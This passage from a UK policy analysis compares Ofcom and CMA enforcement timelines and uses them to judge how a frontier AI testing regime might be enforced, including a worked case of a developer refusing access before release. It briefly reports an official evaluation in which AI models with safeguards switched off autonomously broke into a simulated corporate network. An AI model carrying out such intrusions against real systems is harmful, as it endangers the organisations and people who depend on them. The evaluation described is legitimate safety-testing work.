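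Gathering evidence can also take months, even when the breach is easy to see. Ofcom sent Xgroovy's provider an information notice in September 2025. In November it began treating the lack of an answer as a possible breach, but didn't pursue this after the provider got in touch. Ofcom sent the notice again in March 2026, using new contact details, and again got no answer.

Evidence from large platforms is harder to interpret. Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director for online safety strategy delivery, told peers in October 2025 that there was no industry standard for what safety looks like online. He said Ofcom would first have to set out what to measure, and companies would need time to start measuring it consistently (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Cheshire said that in the Grok case, Ofcom did not know what the chatbot had done until it investigated.

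The company's right to reply adds a fairly predictable amount of time to a case. The cases against AVS, Kick, 8579 and Youngtek each spent 40% to 45% of their total time after the provisional decision. Ofcom gave AVS 20 working days to respond to the provisional decision, even though AVS had ignored its information notice. That was about half of the time AVS's case spent at this stage, and the same period would be about a quarter of the time Youngtek's did. Some companies may have had longer to reply, but Ofcom probably spent much of the remaining time working on the final decision.

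Fines for unanswered information notices are a good measure of how long the procedure itself takes. The regulator knows about the breach as soon as the deadline passes, and these breaches were among the simplest either regulator had to prove. The CMA fined Euro Car Parks about three months after it missed the deadline. Ofcom took five and a half months to fine 4chan and seven and a half to fine Im.ge.

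Confidentiality rules probably delay public information about a case more than they delay the decision. Ofcom has to remove confidential material before it publishes a decision, and it can say little about open cases. In its August 2026 explanation, Ofcom argued that these limits encourage companies to be candid with it. That candour may save time during an investigation, but the limits make it hard for outsiders to know whether a case is moving slowly or has stalled.

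Ofcom is also cautious because it expects large companies to challenge its decisions. Cheshire told MPs that Meta had sued it three times. In the week of the hearing, Ofcom's head of legal was in court, one of two people facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. Cheshire said Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases". Some caution is sensible, but a regulator that brings only cases it is sure to win may take a long time to act, and it learns less about how the courts interpret the Act.

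Ofcom has 450 people working on online safety and regulates more than 220 companies for each of them. Those staff also write codes and supervise companies, so fewer than 450 must be working on investigations. Cheshire thought Ofcom was about the right size overall but said the regulator was asking for more resources for online safety, particularly to enforce the government's forthcoming social media ban for children.

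The CMA's designation cases all met their nine-month limit, which suggests that a legal deadline helps, while Ofcom's investigations have no legal deadline. But a deadline can push difficult work into a later stage without one, as with the rules for Google and Apple.

Ofcom has removed one possible cause of delay. On 15 September 2026 Griffiths told the Lords committee that Ofcom now had the big companies' qualifying worldwide revenue figures, because it had needed them to set its fees.

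### The criticism and Ofcom's reply

Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, told Ofcom's chief executive that she was "deeply disappointed" at how slowly it was enforcing parts of the Act, according to Briefly's *Ofcom at risk of losing public trust over online harms*. Ofcom replied that the delays were beyond its control. PoliticsHome reported that some ministers privately thought Ofcom was too slow and too timid with the major platforms.

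On 27 July 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into the Online Safety Act, citing evidence that the Act was "not working as well as it should" (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny*). The committee is examining Ofcom's pace and enforcement as well as possible flaws in the law. Its notice for the September session mentioned criticism of Ofcom as "slow" and "reactive" (Communications and Digital Committee, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). By mid-November the committee had heard from Ofcom, campaigners, academics and former ministers but had not published a report (UK Parliament, *The Online Safety Act*).

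Ofcom's main defence is that it is more active than it appears. In August it described itself as one of the most active online safety enforcers in the world, with investigations covering more than 100 apps and other services in 18 months. That figure is a reasonable answer to the charge of timidity towards small services, but it doesn't address the complaint about pace, because it counts services investigated, not cases finished.

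Cheshire has been more willing to accept that there is a problem, telling ministers in a letter on 15 July that Ofcom could be "faster, more agile and more outcome-focused" without weakening its decisions (Cheshire, 2026). The letter also set out a review of Ofcom's online safety work. The review covers how Ofcom is organised, whether it has the right skills, whether its powers need to change, and how it divides its effort between writing policy, supervising companies and enforcing the rules.

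Ofcom was due to complete the review in early autumn. On 20 October Cheshire told MPs that the review was nearly finished, but that Cheshire wanted to talk to the Secretary of State before giving them the details. Cheshire also promised to share measures of whether people are safer online. It would also help if Ofcom published the age and stage of every open case, to show whether the review had sped up its work.

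The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *House of Lords Committee seeks views on Online Safety Act*, thinks the inquiry could clarify whether the problems come mainly from implementation, reluctance to enforce, or the design of the law. The timings suggest that all three contribute. Parliament chose a regime that needed codes first, and Ofcom decided to try engaging with the largest platforms before investigating most of them. The months between a provisional decision and a fine depend partly on legal requirements and partly on how quickly Ofcom works.

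### Whether Ofcom is slow by European standards

The European Commission enforces the EU's nearest equivalent, the Digital Services Act, against the largest platforms. Its first fine under that law, €120 million on X, came nearly 24 months after it opened the case. The breaches concerned X's "verified" badges, its register of adverts and researchers' access to its data. The Commission opened the case on 18 December 2023, issued its preliminary findings almost seven months later, in July 2024, and imposed the fine on 5 December 2025.

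Ofcom's X investigation is therefore not unusually long yet, although the Commission had reached its preliminary findings well before this point. The Commission did so by dealing with design and transparency first and leaving X's handling of illegal content, which is closer to what Ofcom is investigating, for later.

Ofcom issued its first fine 24 months after the Online Safety Act began, while the Commission took almost 37 months under the EU's law. But Ofcom's first fine was only £20,000, against 4chan. By early December 2026, the Act was just over 37 months old and Ofcom had not yet fined a major platform, which the Commission had done by that point under the EU's law.

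## How would a UK frontier AI testing regime be enforced, on this evidence?

No UK law requires AI developers to submit models for official testing, and the government isn't planning one for now. In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain it and the UK could lose access to the models. A day earlier, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had urged developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. She included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer.

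### What the AI Security Institute can test now

The AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' consent. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which it published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the Institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The Institute thought the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

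Ordinary customers can't switch off a model's safeguards, so the Institute presumably needed OpenAI's help to run this test. A regulator would struggle to get the same help from an unwilling company.

The Institute's access to models used to be patchier. Developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models, but MPs found in 2024 that the Institute had been unable to access some of them before release (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). A minister has since told MPs that the Institute engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model, according to an exchange on the website Westminster Brief. In October 2026 the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing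 AI risks* (2026).

"Engaged with" could mean anything from a briefing to weeks of testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary co-operation doesn't guarantee it will see a model before release or hear about incidents. Nor does voluntary co-operation guarantee that anyone will act if the Institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

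### The delayed bill and the proposals for a law

The King's Speech of July 2024 promised legislation to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* reported that the government was drafting that bill, but ministers have not introduced it. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

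By autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he argued copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. A lawyer at CMS told her this overstated the position. His argument is also irrelevant to testing, because most models that UK customers use are trained abroad.

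The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. These experts might work inside the companies, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026). For now, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) asks companies to be transparent and offers them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, but a company can decline.

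The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the strongest call for a dedicated AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee is mainly concerned with harm to people's rights, such as discrimination, and its proposals go well beyond testing. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that use their systems (Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). It wants an oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

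The government has proposed some powers of its own in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not passed by 30 November. In September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In October they tabled a new clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical account, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests. The clause could cover an AI developer if, for example, an energy company used the developer's model.

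Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the October amendment more modestly, as a way to understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and consultation would follow. Both descriptions could be right, since a broadly worded power can have a narrow stated purpose. But on Smith's reading, the government asked Parliament for a power to compel some testing about seven weeks before Reynolds rejected mandatory testing.

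The table sets out who would enforce each of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Enforcer | What a developer could face |
|---|---|---|
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2024 | The government | Public naming for refusing pre-release tests |
| Alex Sobel MP's amendment to the cyber bill | The Secretary of State | "Last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models in a security emergency |
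| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | A new AI regulator | Strong sanctions for damaging human rights |
| Government clause, October 2026 (as Smith reads it) | Ministers | Inspection and compulsory tests, then sanctions for refusing |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | The government, accountable to Parliament | Statutory access to models, and powers to restrict or halt deployment |

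The 2024 committee's chair made the call to name developers in a statement on Wired-Gov. Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, proposed the emergency powers in an amendment that UK Parliament lists as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. These powers would apply after an AI system had helped cause a security failure, so they wouldn't get a model tested before release.

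Any of these would take time to set up. Ofcom and the CMA each took about two years after their Act became law to fine a company for breaking its main rules. On the same timetable, a testing law passed at the end of 2027 would produce its first such fine around the end of 2029. Ofcom spent part of that time writing codes, and an AI regulator would have similar work to do. The business committee lists missing definitions of acceptable risk among the ten gaps it identifies, and *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. A law that required only access to the model, with no pass mark, could start sooner.

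### Which developers a UK fine could reach

Ofcom collected money from one company on the UK register and, almost certainly, from one small foreign firm. The CMA's fines went mostly to companies that wanted to keep selling to UK customers. The same two factors, assets in the UK and a wish to trade there, would determine how far a regulator could enforce a fine against an AI developer.

| Developer | UK presence | Closest case |
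|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Headquarters in London; its parent earns large UK revenue | Google under the CMA's search rules |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | London offices and UK customers | The AA, StubHub UK |
| Meta | London offices and large UK revenue | Its own Ofcom cases |
| xAI | Same group as X, which has UK users; its own UK assets are unclear | Ofcom's X investigation |
| Alibaba | Data centres in London; releases open-weight models | Wayfair for the fine, but not for the release |
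| DeepSeek, Moonshot | No apparent UK offices; release open-weight models | 4chan |

Most of the developers with the strongest models are therefore within reach of UK enforcement. Several also seem more willing than 4chan to engage with UK authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind sent representatives to give evidence to MPs on 13 October, including on how they work with the Institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

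However, a London office doesn't guarantee that a regulator can collect a fine, because it may contain little more than staff and rented desks, and may belong to a subsidiary that doesn't owe the fine. Ofcom can hold a related company jointly liable, and the same rule would help in a testing law. A company's continuing UK sales probably matter more than its office, as the CMA's settlements with StubHub UK and Wayfair suggest.

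A UK court would have little to seize from DeepSeek or Moonshot, as with 4chan, but they might behave quite differently from 4chan. AVS seems to have obeyed Ofcom's order without paying its fine, and other foreign sites blocked UK users. A Chinese developer might agree to a test to win British business customers, even if it could safely ignore the penalty for refusing.

Open weights would cause a separate problem even if the developer were based in London. Ofcom's last resort is to ask a court to make other companies cut a service off. For an open-weight model, those companies would be the websites that host the files and the cloud firms that run the model. An order could make the model harder to find, but it wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. Ofcom at first missed one mirror site of the suicide forum, and a popular open-weight model could have thousands of copies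 within days.

### A developer that refuses access 30 days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 30 days. On day 0 a regulator sends the developer an information notice that also demands access for testing, and the developer doesn't answer. The table shows how far the regulator would have got by release day if it moved as fast as Ofcom and the CMA did in real cases. The count starts from the first notice or, for Google, from the opening of the case.

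| Case | Position on day 30 | First fine | Amount for not answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom: AVS | Investigation open, provisional decision 42 days away | Day 126 | £50,000 |
| Ofcom: 4chan | Deadline missed on day 15, no investigation until day 57 | Day 182 | £20,000 |
| Ofcom: Im.ge | Deadline expiring that day | Day 260 | £20,000 |
| CMA, consumer: Euro Car Parks | Deadline still 11 days away | Day 138 | £473,000 |
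| CMA, digital markets: Google search | First month of a designation case | None | None |

The regulator would have achieved very little by release day. If the case followed the AVS timeline, it would have named the developer and opened an investigation. At the same point in the Euro Car Parks case, the company had not yet missed its deadline. The digital markets route is slower, as the CMA took 269 days to designate Google in search and 505 to impose its first rule. The regulator would be further along if the developer were already subject to a binding rule, but the CMA has six months to decide whether a firm has broken one, and it has not yet fined anyone for doing so.

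Some of this delay was avoidable. A regulator could give a developer 15 days to answer, as Ofcom gave 4chan, and issue a provisional decision the next day. Under Ofcom's usual procedure, the developer would then have 20 working days to reply in writing, until day 44. The earliest hearing would be on about day 58, four weeks after the release. Ofcom can shorten this period, but it didn't for AVS.

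A late answer could also be useless. Euro Car Parks started to supply information roughly two weeks after the CMA's provisional decision, on day 101. A developer that started to comply at the same point would be offering access to its model ten weeks after the public release.

The size of the fine matters as well as its timing. Suppose the developer has annual revenue of £10 billion and would earn an extra £50 million in profit for each month of earlier release. Ofcom's largest fine for not answering a notice, £100,000, equals about an hour and a half of that profit. The CMA fined Euro Car Parks 0.75% of its parent's turnover. At that rate the developer would owe £75 million, and refusing the test would save money only if testing would have delayed the release by more than six weeks.

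Neither figure is a forecast. The companies Ofcom fined were small, and it would probably fine a large developer far more. The CMA might settle on a lower fine, since it cut the AA's much larger starting figure by about 97% to keep the fine proportionate. The same percentage cut here would leave about £2.5 million, or a day and a half of the extra profit. Whether refusal would be profitable therefore depends less on the legal maximum than on how much of it a regulator would be willing to impose on a company whose only proven breach was failing to answer a letter.

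### Whether fines would come too late

On these timings, a fine could not stop a particular release. The fastest one came 96 days after the imaginary developer's launch.

The best objection is that the threat of a fine can change a company's behaviour before the regulator imposes one. Companies often changed their practices as soon as they noticed the regulator. The AA began changing its websites on the day the CMA opened its case, X fixed its faulty age restrictions when Ofcom raised the problem, and Itai Tech blocked UK visitors six months before its fine. A large AI developer would also expect to deal with the same regulator at its next release, perhaps months later, so it might well choose a week or two of testing over an investigation.

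That is probably right for a developer that expects to pay and sells its model as an online service. It can also restrict or withdraw the model after release if a late test goes badly, so a regulator that acts on day 101 can still achieve something. The regulator can achieve much less after an open-weight release, because nobody can take back the weights. The business committee treats "irreversible release" as a separate gap for this reason.

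The objection also holds only if developers believe the regulator will act. Ofcom's threats worked on Snap, but nine of the first 11 providers it fined had not paid by October 2026.

Interim court orders could avoid the delay, but only if the regulator proved that a breach was likely and that the harm was too serious to wait. The breach would be easy to show if the developer had ignored a demand for access, but the harm would be much harder to prove, because the regulator wanted the test to find out how dangerous the model was. It might have to rely on the developer's own risk rating or on tests of earlier models. No court has yet considered even a non-interim application of this kind under the Online Safety Act, so it's unclear how a court would treat that evidence.

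### What a UK block would leave out

The Online Safety Act applies to services with links to the UK, so a site that blocks UK visitors properly can end the case against it. If a testing law worked the same way, a developer could avoid a test by not offering its model in the UK.

Blocking a pornography site in the UK largely deals with the harm the law is aimed at, since the children it protects are there. But someone abroad could still use a frontier model blocked in the UK to attack a British hospital. The Prime Minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That doesn't show where the attackers were or which models they used, but a UK block wouldn't stop any who were overseas.

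The block would also deprive the people defending those systems of AI that helps find and fix security flaws. Reynolds worries most that Britain could lose the technology it needs for this work. In the worst case, British defenders would lose access to a model that foreign attackers could still use.

This would probably be rare. A safety test applies to the model itself, and a developer usually sells much the same model everywhere. If it accepted a test to stay in the UK, any fixes would also benefit people in other countries. Similarly, Google responded to the CMA's publisher rule by offering its new controls worldwide. Leaving the UK would also cost a large developer far more than it cost a forum with no British income.

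So the risk depends on the developer. OpenAI or Google would have to give up a large market to avoid a test, and they already co-operate. A developer with few UK customers would lose almost nothing by leaving, and if it released open weights, people in the UK could get the model anyway. A law that applied only to models available in the UK would therefore work best on the companies that least needed it, unless less co-operative developers' models were too weak to need testing. The best open-weight models are currently only months behind the strongest models overall.

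The government's October clause seems to take another approach, covering a developer if essential UK services depend on its model. A developer would find it harder to escape the regime by blocking UK consumers, but it would be just as hard to collect a fine from one with no UK assets.

### Whether large developers would mostly negotiate

Ofcom has mostly pressed the largest platforms for promises instead of fining them, and the CMA has settled all six of the consumer cases it has finished. An AI regulator would therefore be unlikely to start by fining OpenAI.

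The developer and the regulator would probably negotiate more over the terms of a test than over whether to allow it. They would have to agree how many days the testers had, whether they got a version of the model without safeguards, which internal records they saw and what they could publish. Liam Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. There may have been good security reasons for that, but it shows that a company can co-operate with a check and still limit what the public learns from it.

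These arguments could use up most of a 30-day window without the developer refusing anything. It might offer an interview in the first week, a restricted version of the model in the third and full access two days before release. The regulator would find these steps harder to punish than silence because each would look constructive. Ofcom had a similar experience with Snap, whose first revised assessment wasn't good enough, and the process took months.

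The comparison with Ofcom has an obvious weakness, though. Ofcom has 450 staff to regulate over 100,000 companies, many of which it has to find first. An AI regulator would deal with perhaps one or two dozen well-known developers. It could assign a team to each, learn about releases in advance and agree the terms of access long before a launch. The AI Security Institute already has such relationships with developers, and annual funding that Metreweli put at £80 million. The November Budget added £500 million, but that also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

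Reputation should also matter more. Euro Car Parks fought for two months to keep its name out of the CMA's announcement. An AI company that sells to banks and governments would presumably object at least as strongly to a public notice that it had refused a safety test. A regulator could publish that notice before release day, so it is the only penalty in the worked example that would arrive in time. It is also close to what MPs asked for in 2024 and would need little new law.

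These are strong reasons to expect better co-operation than Ofcom got from pornography sites, but they don't show that a regulator would be tougher. With so few developers, the Institute could lose access to a large share of frontier models if it had a serious dispute with one of them. Ofcom could also practise on small companies before taking on Meta, whereas an AI regulator's first contested case could easily be against one of the richest companies in the world.

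### Whether compulsion would improve access

The case for a legal duty is that voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most. A developer benefits from an ordinary test, which gives it free expert work and outside support for its safety claims. It has less reason to cooperate when it is in a close race with a competitor and a bad result could delay the launch. In 2024 some developers withheld models from the Institute despite what they had agreed at Bletchley Park, and the government had no legal power to compel them. Access seems to have improved since then without a law. That weakens the argument but doesn't answer it, because the Institute has not yet dealt with a major developer that thinks a test will prevent a release.

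Developers may be less hostile to intervention than expected. Burnham told MPs that the leading companies were themselves worried about the pace of development, and that people in them had told him intervention was needed. They may have meant international rules that also bind their competitors, so this is weak evidence that they would support a British testing law.

Compulsion could make developers less open with the Institute. A developer can now share an unfinished model or an embarrassing result knowing that it can't be fined for what the testers find. If the same information could lead to a penalty, the company might supply only what the law required. The Institute's access would then be guaranteed but might be less useful. Keeping testing and enforcement in separate bodies may reduce the problem, but a company would still wonder what the testers passed on.

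Ofcom and the CMA offer some evidence that companies can co-operate informally with regulators that have formal powers over them. Meta has sued Ofcom three times and still agreed to new protections for teenagers. It also told the CMA about its Muse agent several weeks before launch, though no law required it to. But neither case shows what happens when a regulator starts to compel companies that already co-operate voluntarily. The Institute has much more voluntary co-operation to lose than Ofcom did.

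A second worry is delay. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no testing law, so its figure doesn't measure how much delay one would cause. If the whole difference between the UK and EU figures came from stricter European rules, similar rules in the UK would affect about one more release in 25. Even a single missing model could matter a great deal if it was the best one available for cyber defence. A test before release could also cause longer delays than the EU's rules do, unless the developer ran it alongside its own tests.

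American retaliation, through tariffs or lawsuits against the regulator, is the hardest risk to estimate. Nearly all the developers that a UK fine could reach are American. But the US government has worked with the AI Security Institute on the latest models, so it might object less to safety tests than to a rule about app store fees. It would probably object more if British officials could hold back the release of an American model, or if they asked for information it considered sensitive.

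The CMA's binding rules for Google suggest that American pressure doesn't rule out enforcement. But that pressure could easily make ministers prefer requests to orders, and at the moment they can only make requests.
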